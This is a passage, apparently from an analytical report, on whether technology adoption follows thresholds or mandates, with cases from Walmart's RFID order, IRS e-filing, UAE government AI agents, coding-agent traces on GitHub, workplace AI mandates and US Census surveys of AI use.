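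Walmart's stores seemed to benefit. *Does RFID Reduce Out of Stocks?* compared 12 Walmart stores that used the tags with 12 that did not. The stores with tags had fewer empty shelves, and within those stores tagged products did better than untagged ones. Suppliers also lose sales when a shelf is empty, so they shared in the gain. But the results were preliminary, and they did not show that a supplier would earn back the cost of its tags.

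Tags also worked badly on goods such as tinned soup and shampoo, because metal reflects radio waves and liquid absorbs them. If a tag costs 15 cents and saves 20 cents when a reader detects it (both invented figures), tagging saves money only if readers detect more than three-quarters of the tags. Every case needs a new tag, so a supplier that loses money on each tag loses more as it tags more cases. A tax preparer, by contrast, buys software once and can use it for hundreds of returns. Forrester advised Walmart to limit the order to products with little metal or liquid, such as clothing, DVDs and prescription drugs.

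The threat behind the order was also weak. Procter & Gamble was one of the suppliers Walmart had ordered to tag, but Walmart could hardly stop selling its products because customers wanted them. Roy Wildeman, a Forrester analyst quoted by ITBusiness.ca, said most suppliers were "willing to risk not being the perfect trading partner". *L* would have been very large if Walmart had dropped a supplier, but suppliers seem to have judged π to be close to zero.

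In January 2005 GlobeSt's *Wal-Mart's RFID Day Passes* treated the spread of the tags as only a matter of time. The deadline had already slipped to early February. Many of the top suppliers then more or less met the requirement for the Texas centres, according to RetailWire (2009), but the extension to all suppliers by the end of 2006 "never happened". Four years after the announcement, Baseline's *Wal-Mart's Faltering RFID Initiative* reported that the promised savings had not appeared and that inventory had grown by 9 per cent in a quarter when sales grew by 5.6 per cent. So few products carried tags that these company-wide figures are weak evidence of whether the technology worked, but they do help explain why Walmart did not press harder.

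Walmart returned to radio tags in 2010, this time on individual garments such as jeans and underwear. Clothing was one of the categories Forrester had recommended. In 2022 Walmart required the tags in several more departments, including toys and electronics.

### Whether adoption predicted the order

The level of adoption at the time of the order was very different in each case:

| Order | Adoption when announced | Adoption just before it took effect | Afterwards |
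|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart's radio tags (2003) | A few niche uses | Trials with eight large suppliers | Most large suppliers tagged a handful of products |
| Hospital records (2009) | 9% with all ten functions | 16% | 84% in 2015 |
| E-filing by paid preparers (2009) | 75% | 78% | 89% in the first year |

No single level of adoption fits all three cases. High adoption did not guarantee an order, since e-filing of self-prepared tax returns passed 70 per cent in 2011 without one. Low adoption was probably one reason the government paid hospitals to adopt electronic records, as a government has little reason to pay for something that is already spreading quickly. Three cases can't rule out a weaker tendency for orders to follow adoption, and a larger sample might show one, especially if it included the 22 state e-filing rules.

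The gains to whoever issues the order explain more. The IRS saved about $3.10 on every return filed electronically instead of on paper, according to GAO, and could have saved about $148 million in 2009 if the remaining paper returns had been filed electronically. At the same saving per return, it could have saved about $280 million in 2001, when there were nearly twice as many paper returns. The savings therefore favored an early order, but one would have forced many more preparers to change how they worked, and Congress had forbidden it.

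Walmart could order suppliers to use radio tags when almost nobody used them because it expected the suppliers to pay. This made the order cheap to issue but hard to enforce. With hospital records, the government instead paid first and penalised later, and the main limit was how much money Congress would spend.

Outside events also affected the dates, and a model containing only adoption figures would have missed them. The hospital payments passed when they did because Congress was looking for ways to spend money in a recession. The e-filing rule was a small part of a law that mainly extended unemployment benefits and a tax credit for home buyers. Congress had told the IRS to study ways to increase e-filing but passed the rule before the study was finished.

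The e-filing order, however, came with some warning. By February 2008 e-filing had missed Congress's target, a new deadline was four years away, and the Oversight Board had publicly asked for the power to require preparers to e-file. Someone who followed tax policy could reasonably have forecast an order within a few years, though probably not the month. Here the gap between adoption and an official target was a better predictor of the order than adoption itself.

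Orders to adopt a technology can also spread by imitation. After Walmart's announcement, the US Department of Defense issued its own tagging requirement, and retailers including Target and Best Buy followed. The organisations that issue orders may therefore have their own threshold, separate from the one for those that must obey. Each additional customer that demands tags lets a supplier spread the cost of readers and software over more sales. This should have helped Walmart's order succeed, but the cost and poor reliability of the tags evidently outweighed the benefit.

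### Governments that order the use of AI agents

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in directing its government to use AI agents. On 23 April 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a plan to move half of government sectors and services within two years to agents that decide and act autonomously. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* is the official record. Sharjah 24's *UAE to deploy Agentic AI across 50% of government within 2 years* (2026) adds that the target also covers government operations.

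The cabinet later approved the services to be converted in the first phase and a programme to train 80,000 federal employees, according to another Dubai Media Office release. By August, work had begun on using agents in policy and strategy, and Noqta (2026) reports that two central government bodies had set higher targets than the national one.

Sheikh Mohammed said the UAE would be the first government in the world to use agents on a large scale, so high adoption elsewhere did not prompt this plan. A government that wants to be first has a reason to issue its order while few others have adopted, whereas a threshold model predicts that adoption becomes more likely as more others adopt.

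The UAE government also has advantages that Walmart lacked. It pays for the agents, expects to benefit from them and employs the people who must use them, much like a company that tells its programmers to use coding agents. The plan is strictly a mandate only if ministries that miss the target are penalised. Ministries may also comply superficially, as Walmart's suppliers did. A ministry could count a service as converted when an agent handles one step of it, so the 50 per cent figure will mean little without a measure of how much of the work agents do.

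In June 2026, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which sets technology standards for federal agencies, published requirements for managing agents and keeping them under human control. The requirements apply only to agencies that choose to use agents. They could slow adoption, because safeguards add to the cost *c*, or speed it up, because they give cautious officials a standard to point to if something goes wrong.

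## Coding agents on GitHub, 2025 to 2026

Outsiders will find it hard to check how many government services in the United Arab Emirates run on agents, but the use of agents in software is easier to check because much of the code is public. GitHub, a website that hosts hundreds of millions of software projects, keeps a dated history of the changes to each one. Coding agents, which read a project's files, edit them, run the tests and try again, often leave traces in that history. The first coding agents appeared in 2024, and by the spring of 2025 nearly every large AI company had released one.

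### Finding the traces

In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) looked for these traces in about 129,000 projects. They kept only projects with at least 5,000 lines of code, 10 stars (bookmarks from other users) and 100 commits (saved changes), including one in the previous three months. They finalized the list on 29 August 2025.

Many agents read their instructions from a file in the project with a standard name. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses CLAUDE.md, and the code editor Cursor uses .cursorrules. A project with such a file counts as an adopter. A project also counts if its list of files to leave out of the public copy includes an agent's file, since a developer probably has that file on their own computer.

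Agents can also sign their work. Claude Code normally adds a line to each commit naming itself as co-author. OpenAI's Codex usually doesn't sign commits, but it submits its work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before they enter the main version. These often carry the label "codex" or come from a branch whose name begins with "codex/", so Robbes and colleagues searched for both.

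The researchers preferred missing an agent to counting one that wasn't there. For example, the makers of the agent Aider recommend keeping its instructions in a file called CONVENTIONS.md. The researchers ignored that filename because many projects use it for advice to human contributors.

At the end of October 2025, 7.9 per cent of the projects contained agent files. The researchers checked nearly 16,000 projects without such files and found commits signed by agents in 8.6 per cent of them. Applying that rate to every project without agent files brought the total to 15.9 per cent, their low estimate.

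The high estimate allows for agents that leave no trace. Only 54 per cent of the projects with file traces also had visible agent commits. If commits reveal agents equally often in projects without agent files, the true rate in those projects is 8.6 per cent divided by 0.54, or about 16 per cent, and the total is 22.6 per cent. The researchers call this a very rough approximation. Some of the other 46 per cent may have set up an agent and never used it, which would make the correction too large.

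### What the researchers miss or miscount

Developers can easily hide an agent's involvement. One setting in Claude Code turns off its signature, and some people commit the agent's work themselves. Robbes and colleagues found a developer who used an automated process to remove the labels from Codex's pull requests.

Searching for only one kind of trace can miss almost all of a coding agent's activity. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) reports a search of more than 180 million repositories, the folders in which projects store their code. The search found 850,157 commits by Claude Code up to the autumn of 2025, but only 28,154 of them, or 3.3 per cent, came from the agent's own account. The rest were under human names, with a signature in the commit message. Codex, by contrast, appeared mostly in pull requests. A separate collection listed 814,522 Codex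 pull requests, while Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 Codex commits.

Robbes and colleagues miss much less because they combine files, commits and pull requests. But their total still depends on which signs they know to look for, and that list keeps growing. It covered 48 agents in October 2025, and their charts covered 56 tools by April 2026.

The count can also be too high. When a developer merges a pull request as a single commit, the researchers attribute all of it to the agent, even if a person wrote most of it. A project that stops using agents usually stays in the count because its old commits remain. To check how common this was, the researchers examined the 500 projects with the largest drops to zero in their share of agent-assisted commits. Half had updated an agent's file since the drop, so they were probably still using an agent without its signature. Some of the other half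 may have stopped using agents.

Robbes and colleagues think that, on balance, they are undercounting, and they are probably right. The traces are also nearly permanent, which is a bigger problem for forecasters than the undercount, because adoption should fall when it is below critical mass and a measure that rarely goes down would not show the fall.

### Established projects and new ones

The researchers repeated the count in February and April 2026. In April they also applied the same rules to nearly 13,000 projects created after 29 August 2025. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) reports the results. The mid-October range in the table comes from another paper by the same team, *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026).

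| Date of count | Projects | Low estimate (%) | High estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-October 2025 | Established | 15 | 19 |
| 31 October 2025 | Established | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| 21 February 2026 | Established | 22.2 | 28.7 |
| Early April 2026 | Established | 26.5 | 32.9 |
| Early April 2026 | Created after August 2025 | 71.8 | 76.2 |

The high estimate rose by more than three points in the second half of October, while the low estimate rose by less than one. Adoption is very unlikely to have grown that fast in two weeks, so the method of calculation probably explains much of the jump. The low estimates are safer for measuring growth.

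New projects also use agents more heavily. Agents assisted more than 20 per cent of commits in 41.2 per cent of new projects and 21.1 per cent of established ones. Those shares appear to cover only projects with visible agent files, and such files are four times as common in new projects. If so, the gap would be wider among all projects, at roughly 27 per cent of new projects and 5 per cent of established ones.

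The true gap may be even wider. The median commit without any sign of an agent adds 10 lines in established projects and 29 in new ones. Robbes and colleagues find it implausible that people suddenly began writing three times as much per commit, and suspect that many of these commits in new projects are unsigned agent work.

The selection criteria could exaggerate the gap, however. A project that reaches 100 commits and 5,000 lines within a few months has grown fast, and agents make that easier. In the new group, 72 per cent of the youngest projects have agent files, against 44 per cent of the oldest. Either this selection or rising adoption of agents among founders would produce that pattern. Many of the new projects are themselves tools for AI agents, and one prolific developer created 110 of the repositories with agent traces.

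Comparing projects within the same company removes some of this bias. At Microsoft, 63 per cent of 52 new projects had agent files or listed them as excluded, against 31 per cent of 934 established ones. At Amazon, the figures were 75 per cent of 24 new projects and 17 per cent of 415 established ones. There were few new projects, and all of them still had to pass the size test, but enthusiasts building agent tools at home do not fully explain the gap.

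### When established projects would reach half

A simple extrapolation assumes a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent, on which the logarithm of the odds of adoption rises by the same amount every month. In mid-October 2025 the low estimate of 15 per cent gave odds of 0.15/0.85, whose logarithm is −1.73. The logarithm was −1.25 on 21 February and −1.02 in early April. It is zero at 50 per cent adoption, so from early April it had to rise by another 1.02 to reach that level.

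| Interval | Low estimate (%) | Rise in log-odds per month | Months from April 2026 to 50% | Date of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-October to 21 February | 15 to 22.2 | 0.11 | 9 | January 2027 |
| 21 February to early April | 22.2 to 26.5 | 0.17 | 6 | October 2026 |

Starting from the 15.9 per cent of 31 October gives the same 0.11 for the first interval.

The earlier date has passed, but there is no published count to test it against. The latest count in the series appears to be from April 2026, and *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), a study from September, still cites the February range. Use has grown since. OpenAI reported more than 5 million weekly Codex users in June 2026, according to *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), but that figure does not measure how many projects use it.

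Neither date is very reliable, because the researchers changed how they detect agents. In October they estimated hidden adopters from a sample of projects, but by April they had checked the commits of all the projects and were looking for more agents. The second interval lasted only six weeks, so small changes in measured adoption have a large effect on the estimated growth rate. If better detection accounts for one point of the 4.3-point rise, the monthly growth in log-odds drops from 0.17 to 0.13 and the projected October date moves to about December.

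The forecast also depends on the assumed ceiling for adoption, because some of the projects that were active in August 2025 have probably stopped changing and will never adopt an agent. With a ceiling of 60 per cent instead of 100, the same data imply that adoption will reach 50 per cent nine to fourteen months after April 2026.

The two growth rates may also misrepresent the pace of adoption. The researchers dated each project's earliest trace of a coding agent using a single set of rules, which tracks the pace better than comparing separate counts does. Adoption slowed between September and December 2025 and then accelerated sharply at the start of 2026, so the 0.11 growth rate averages a slow autumn with a fast January.

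The extrapolation also covers only the projects on the August 2025 list, and GitHub keeps gaining new ones. Adding these raises the low estimate for April from 26.5 to 30.6 per cent, an increase almost as large as what the established projects gained between February and April. At the same two growth rates, adoption would then reach 50 per cent in about five to seven months, instead of six to nine for the established projects alone.

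### Founding new projects and persuading old ones

Adoption can grow even if nobody changes their mind. Let *x* be the share of all projects that use agents, *b* the share of new projects that do, and *g* the number of new projects each month as a fraction of the total. If no existing project changes its practice,

d*x*/d*t* = *g*(*b* − *x*).

About 12,800 new projects qualified in just over seven months, so *g* is about 1.4 per cent a month. With *b* at 72 per cent and *x* at 26.5, new projects raise *x* by about 0.6 percentage points a month. This gain shrinks as *x* approaches *b*, so new projects alone would take more than four years to bring *x* to 50 per cent.

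Adoption among established projects rose by about 3 percentage points a month between February and April 2026, so they still contributed roughly five times as much to the overall rise as new projects did. Even among the oldest tenth of projects, all more than a decade old, the share with file traces rose from 4.7 per cent in October to 10.8 per cent in April, though better detection may account for part of this.

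Khosravani and Mockus studied a sample of 100 projects that had adopted GitHub's agent, Copilot. One cluster had set it up within six days of the project's start, and another added it years or even decades later. Of 28 projects using a different agent, OpenHands, 19 had adopted it within 30 days of starting.

If *b* is fixed, new projects pull adoption towards *b* from any starting point, so there is no critical mass below which it falls back. If founders copy what others do, *b* depends on *x*, and there could be a critical mass below which *b* is less than *x*. Below that level, new projects would use agents less than existing ones and lower the average.

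The evidence doesn't show anything like this. At both dates measured, newer projects used agents much more than older ones. In October 2025, 21 per cent of the youngest tenth of projects had file traces of agents, against 8 per cent of all projects. In April 2026, 60 per cent of new projects had them, against 15 per cent of established ones. If coding agents ever had a critical mass on GitHub, adoption probably passed it before reaching 8 per cent on this measure.

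Better products could explain much of the growth without any imitation. Robbes and colleagues found that adoption sped up at the end of February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, and again in mid-May, around the release of Codex and several other agents. The surge in early 2026 followed the release of stronger models at the end of 2025. This looks a lot like Weber's example of people opening umbrellas when it rains, with many developers responding to the same event. A coding agent is also useful to someone working alone, so it is closer to a colour television than to a fax machine, which is useful only if other people have one.

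Developers may have heard about each release from colleagues and copied those colleagues. The dates are not enough to distinguish the two explanations, but they show that a forecaster watching only the share of adopters in the autumn of 2025 would have seen a slowdown and probably failed to predict what came next.

Some organisations decide for many projects at once. By October 2025, ioBroker had put agent files in all 48 of its projects, almost overnight. Adoption then jumps without projects crossing their individual thresholds one after another. Employers can cause the same kind of jump by deciding for their staff.

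### From option to requirement at work

Shopify, an online-shopping company, has told all its employees that using AI well is "a fundamental expectation", and Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, has dismissed engineers who didn't adopt the tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives both examples and uses the word "mandate" for everything from a stated expectation to an enforced rule. Only Coinbase's policy clearly penalises refusal. The penalty was severe, and after the first dismissals its engineers had good reason to think it likely.

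Other employers have mainly made agents easy to get. In early 2026, Microsoft began rolling out two command-line agents, Claude Code and its own GitHub Copilot CLI. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) covers this rollout.

He and colleagues studied an order given at a company that makes customer-support software. In June 2025 the chief technology officer e-mailed the company's several hundred engineers and told them to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for the tools and set no limit on their use. The data cover 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

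| Measure | Before the order | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests labelled as written by AI (%) | Near 0 | About 90 |
| Pull requests with a human review (%) | 89 | 68 |
| Pull requests with an automated review (%) | About 19 | About 84 |
| Pull requests with a written human comment (%) | About 39 | About 21 |

The company met its target, but not until the tenth month. Output barely changed when the order came out. Each developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI, and rose further as they used it more. Someone judging the order after six months would probably have called it a failure.

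To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after starting to use AI with how output changed over the same months for others at the company whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that, by April 2026, AI use had multiplied output by 1.46. The rest of the doubling came from changes that affected everyone, which could include the order, better models or automated reviewers. Other methods gave smaller estimates for the effect of starting to use AI, and one of these could not be distinguished from zero. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output and the lightest users gained nothing, though productive people may simply use AI more.

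People don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure how useful the extra code was.

The order probably got people to start. Many developers took up Claude Code in the following months, but the company introduced the tool at about the same time, so either the order or the new tool could have caused the increase. Even so, 113 of the 564 developers with at least three active months never used either of the tools the researchers tracked, though some of them may have left before the tools arrived.

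Within the company, starting to use AI raised output by 44 per cent in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12 per cent in older ones, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. Age may not be the real cause of the gap, because the newer code also uses more modern programming languages. Still, the gap resembles the one between new and established projects on GitHub, even though the whole company had the same target and tools. Requiring employees to use agents doesn't make old code easier for agents to work on.

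Meanwhile, automated review had become the default. After June 2025, 82 per cent of pull requests received an automated review, whether or not the author had used AI that month. The load on each human reviewer had doubled, so going back to human review alone would have been difficult. The company never ordered its staff to depend on automated review, and agents may become infrastructure this way more often than through an explicit rule.

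### Letting agents act without review

Firms can use agents more while trusting them less. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. The site asked companies that deploy autonomous agents whether they let some changes go into production (the live systems customers use) after automated checks alone. The share of companies that did so or were preparing to within a year was 75 per cent in July 2026 and 56 per cent in August.

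The August figure combines 32 per cent who already allowed such changes with 24 per cent who were preparing to. Another 42 per cent expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20 per cent in July. The fall may therefore be mostly due to firms dropping their plans rather than withdrawing permission they had already given.

August's survey had 140 respondents, of whom 16 per cent did not deploy autonomous agents, so the 56 per cent is based on about 118 answers. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 9 points. If July's group was about as large and both samples were random, chance alone would be unlikely to produce a 19-point fall. But neither sample was random, since both consisted of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. The two surveys also did not follow the same people.

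People with the final say on buying AI made up 44 per cent of respondents in July and 53 per cent in August. This change doesn't explain the fall, because the figure dropped even further among them, from 88 to 61 per cent. The July and August respondents could still differ in other ways, such as industry or how long they had been using agents. Two surveys a month apart can't establish a trend, and a third might well give a figure in between.

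Failures that testing missed are a plausible reason for more caution. Of the August respondents whose companies test AI systems before release, 61 per cent said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers in the previous year. Plumb notes that the surveys do not show what caused the change. The share of firms using OpenAI's own testing tools rose from 31 to 59 per cent, so firms did not turn away from automated testing.

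If the fall is real, it would be a retreat that does not show up in counts of adopters. A company that goes back to having a person approve its agents' changes is still an adopter, and its agents may write as much code as before. A signed commit on GitHub does not show how much of the code a person read.

A survey answer can't establish how closely people are checking either. At the company He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of pull requests without comment both before and after the order, while reviews with a written comment became much rarer. A firm with that record could truthfully tell VentureBeat that it keeps a person in the loop.

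## American firms' forecasts of their own AI use

The US Census Bureau, unlike VentureBeat, surveys a random sample of American businesses. Every two weeks it asks whether they use AI and whether they expect to be using it in six months. Comparing the expected use with the use reported six months later shows how well firms forecast their own adoption. The questions cover all kinds of AI, not just agents.

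### The survey and its changes of wording

Each year the Census Bureau selects about 1.2 million businesses for its Business Trends and Outlook Survey and splits them into six panels (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, 2026). Each panel of about 200,000 receives the questionnaire every 12 weeks, so six consecutive surveys cover the whole sample once. Answering is voluntary. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Allen (2026) reports an average of about 20,000 responses per survey in late 2025, or one in ten of the businesses surveyed.

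From September 2023 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7 per cent said yes at the start and about 10 per cent by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau changed the phrase to "any of its business functions". An insurance broker who used a chatbot only to draft e-mails could correctly have answered no before the change and yes after it.

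The first survey with the new wording put reported AI use at 17.3 per cent, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. A government shutdown had stopped the survey for six weeks just before, and the Bureau never ran the two wordings side by side. Allen found that the change raised reported use by 47 per cent in professional services and by 159 per cent in manufacturing, so no single correction factor would join the two series. Manufacturers had probably been using AI in the office more than on the production line.

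On the new wording, the national share rose to 24.6 per cent by 4 October 2026. The Bureau then changed the question again because of an executive order, and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The two surveys since then gave 24.2 and 25.0 per cent, so the new name seems to have made little difference nationally.

Willison also averaged the six surveys up to 4 October by firm size. The table shows those averages alongside Allen's figures for the number of firms and workers in each size group.

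| Employees | Share of US firms (%) | Share of employment (%) | Firms using AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95.0 | 26.6 | 21–24 |
| 50–99 | 2.6 | 7.6 | 27.9 |
| 100–249 | 1.5 | 9.7 | 33.5 |
| 250 or more | 0.9 | 56.2 | 40.7 |

AI use rises with firm size, except that the rate is slightly higher among firms with one to four employees (23.3 per cent) than among those with five to nine (21.1 per cent). Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 57 per cent of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions.

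### Expected and actual use

*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, published in July 2026 by Highfill and Samuels, two economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), compares firms' expected AI use with their actual use. Adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and most recently close to expectations. On average the forecasts came within 2 percentage points of actual use, according to BEA's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, though accuracy varied greatly between industries.

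Two percentage points is a generous margin when only 4 per cent of firms use AI. A fairer test compares the firms' forecasts with a forecast of no change.

| Forecast made | Using AI then (%) | Expected in six months (%) | Actual six months later (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2023 | 3.7 | More than 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Start of 2025 | About 6 | About 9 | About 9 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 18 | 22 | 21 |

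The first row uses TechInformed's account of the paper, in which firms expected the share to grow by over a quarter and it grew by 14 per cent. Their forecast missed by about 0.4 percentage points, only slightly better than the 0.5-point error from assuming no change. The second row is from Allen. The third combines the expectation in Bonney and colleagues with Kent Applied's figures for May to July 2026. In both later cases, the firms' forecasts were within about one point, while assuming no change would have missed by about 3.

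Forecasts from early 2026 look slightly low. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, between 20 and 23 per cent of firms surveyed from December to May expected to be using AI within six months. The actual share in late September and October was about 24 per cent. Firms in finance and professional services also underestimated the growth in their AI use up to the second quarter of 2026.

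Firms may be getting better at forecasting their own AI use, as Highfill and Samuels suggest, but the task has also been easier. The share of firms using AI has grown quite steadily since the survey question was reworded, and a firm can usually see six months ahead because it has already set a budget or started a trial. The earlier errors came when the pace was changing. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fitted two straight lines to the old series and found that growth rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024.

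Poleg chose the date that fitted best and calls the result exploratory. An ordinary S-curve would also produce part of the steepening. The log-odds of adoption rose by about 0.5 a year under both the old wording and the new one. At that rate, adoption gains 1.9 points a year at 4 per cent and 3.7 points a year at 8 per cent, with no change in behaviour. The rest of the acceleration may be real, but there is little sign of a sudden break that would suggest firms had passed a critical mass.

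If the log-odds of adoption keep rising at 0.5 a year, half of American firms will be using some kind of AI in early 2029. If adoption can reach at most 60 per cent of firms instead of 100, the same data imply early 2030.

### Why good short forecasts may not reveal a cascade

There is less evidence on longer forecasts. In 2025, 32 per cent of respondents to a McKinsey survey expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) found that this was about double the share who reported a reduction a year later. Employment is harder to predict than use, because a firm can start using AI quickly, so the gap doesn't show that one-year forecasts of adoption would be as inaccurate.

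Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. On average 69 per cent of firms used AI, and 75 per cent of executives expected their firm to use it within three years. They argue that extrapolation is unreliable when a technology changes this fast and that nobody knows enough to predict every part of the economy, but that executives at least know their own firms.

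This is a reasonable argument for adding up individual plans if firms decide independently, but it is much weaker if they respond to one another. Suppose that before anyone has started rioting in Granovetter's crowd of 100, with thresholds from 0 to 99, a pollster asks each person whether they are going to riot. Only the instigator says yes. The others answer honestly that they would not riot as things stand, so the pollster forecasts one rioter when there will be 100.

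People who could foresee the whole chain would answer differently, but a manager would need to know competitors' thresholds to foresee a chain of AI adoption. A poll of plans taken during the riot, when 30 people are rioting and one more is ready to join, would forecast only 31 rioters. The Census forecasts could therefore be accurate every six months and still give no warning of a cascade. Actual AI use repeatedly far above the forecasts might be an early sign of a cascade, although a much better AI model would produce the same pattern.

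### The decline of September 2025

In September 2025 many readers of the Census figures thought large firms were giving up on AI. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote of a slowdown and published a chart in which the six-survey average for firms with more than 250 employees fell from about 14 per cent to 12. Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘Human skills’ are at a premium again*, took this to mean that big companies were "backpedaling". Holmes, in *Census Bureau Says Corporate AI Adoption is Slowing*, also reported a fall, from a June peak of roughly 15 per cent.

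Large firms make up only 2.2 per cent of survey responses, about 440 firms in each survey and 2,600 in a six-survey average. With samples that small, chance alone would often move the average by a point, and occasionally by nearly 2. The drop was at the edge of that range, and measuring from the peak of a fluctuating series makes any later fall look bigger.

Some of the fall could also come from a change in the sample rather than from firms giving up AI. The Bureau replaces its whole sample every year, and in 2025 it did so on 14 July, soon after the peak. By the time of Slok's chart, about half of the surveys in the average came from the new sample.

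By contrast, Kobie's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* reported that 13.7 per cent of all respondents expected to be using AI within six months, up from 9.2 per cent at the end of 2024. Nobody can check that forecast, because the Bureau changed the question before the six months ended.

When Willison redrew the chart in November 2026, AI use among large firms had risen from around 30 per cent in February to 40.7 per cent in October. Because of the new wording, we cannot tell whether the 2025 dip was real. It clearly did not last, and anyone who had concluded from it that AI had fallen short of critical mass in large firms would have been wrong within months. Even a real dip would not have been strong evidence for that conclusion, because use can fall for a while before rising further, as the earlier curve with fading novelty showed.

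### Why other sources give much higher rates

At the end of 2025 the Census share of firms using AI was 18 per cent. Around then, the Atlanta Federal Reserve's survey of executives gave a figure of 78 per cent, and in a survey of individuals 41 per cent of workers said they used generative AI in their jobs. Allen compares the three figures and thinks they differ mainly because they count different things. The Census figure weights all firms equally, whatever their size, while the Atlanta figure weights them by employment and so approximates the share of workers whose employer uses AI.

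Weighting by employment probably explains less than Allen thought. Applying the October 2026 rates in the table above to each group's share of employment raises the overall figure from about 23 per cent to 34. Bonney and colleagues did the calculation properly for the winter of 2025–26 and got 32 per cent, compared with 18 unweighted, which closes 14 points of a 60-point gap.

Most of the rest must come from who answers and what they count as use. About a tenth of Census respondents say they don't know whether their firm uses AI, while an executive may know about a tool that one department is trying. Allen suggests that firms may read the Census question as being about substantial use, and that senior leaders may feel pressure to report using AI as a sign of efficiency. Bonney and colleagues found that employees used AI for work in 23 per cent of firms, while 18 per cent of firms used it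 in a business function, so some firms answer no even though their staff use it.

Payment records avoid some of these problems. Ramp, a corporate card provider, tracks which of its customers pay AI companies. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half did in September 2026, when the Census share was about 24 per cent. Ramp's figure should be too low because it leaves out free tools and AI built into other software. It is still higher than the Census share, probably because firms that choose a newer card company are also quicker to buy AI.

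Suppose someone had forecast that AI would spread unaided once 40 per cent of American firms used it. On the Census figures the country is well short of that level. On Ramp's it has passed it, and on the executive surveys it passed it before 2026. A threshold also means something different in each:

- In the Census data, 57 per cent of the firms have fewer than five employees. A critical mass there would mostly describe very small businesses watching other very small businesses.
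- In the data of Yotzov and colleagues, most firms already use AI and executives expect only 6 more points in three years. If there was a critical mass for using any AI at all, those firms have passed it, and the open question is depth. The executives who answered used AI for 1.5 hours a week on average.
- In Ramp's data an adopter is a customer that pays. This suits a test of critical mass better than the traces on GitHub, which stay after a project stops using agents, because a firm that cancels its subscriptions drops out of the count.

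Executive surveys can also level off while the Census series climbs. In the Dallas Fed's *Special Questions* (2026), two-thirds of 313 Texas executives said in May that their firms used AI, the same share as in December 2025 and up from 59 per cent a year earlier.

### Agents in McKinsey's survey

None of these figures shows how many firms use agents. The best recent numbers are from McKinsey, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells advice on deploying AI. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 40 per cent of respondents at organisations with revenues above $1 billion said their employer was scaling AI agents in at least one function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22 per cent.

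"Scaling" implies more use than experimenting, but respondents judge for themselves whether they are scaling, and the term covers both a company with agents in one department and one that relies on them to operate. Most of the organisations McKinsey counts as smaller are also much larger than a typical firm in the Census sample.

Large firms could be past a critical mass while smaller ones have settled below it. Cost is a simpler explanation. A large company can spread the work of connecting agents to its systems over more employees, and about 20 per cent of all respondents said operating costs had constrained their use of AI. Two readings a year apart can't show whether smaller firms have settled at their current level or only paused, but they do count against the idea that adoption by large firms leads smaller ones to follow within a year.

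### Firms that copy successful neighbours

In September 2026, Almirall, Willmott and Cortés published a model of how such a pull might work. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* simulates 1,000 firms, each of which can see only a few others. The model covers "digital" technology in general, and they present it as an explanation of a mechanism rather than a forecast.

Each simulated period has three steps. First, firms without the technology grow by 15 per cent on average and firms with it by 150 per cent, with large random variation in both cases. Next, new firms replace any that have shrunk to almost nothing. Then each firm without the technology considers only the neighbours worth more than it is, and adopts the technology if a large enough share of them have it. The average threshold is 70 per cent.

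A firm might have one neighbour that is worth more than it and has the technology, and three that are worth less and don't. If it copied the majority, it would not adopt. But it looks only at neighbours worth more than itself, so it adopts. Early adopters soon join that group, because if an adopter and a non-adopter both start at 100, after one period they will on average be worth 250 and 115.

Adoption ended at about 1 per cent when firms copied the crowd and at 90 per cent when they copied successful neighbours. In the latter case, 99 per cent of runs were cascades, meaning that adoption passed one half after a rapid take-off.

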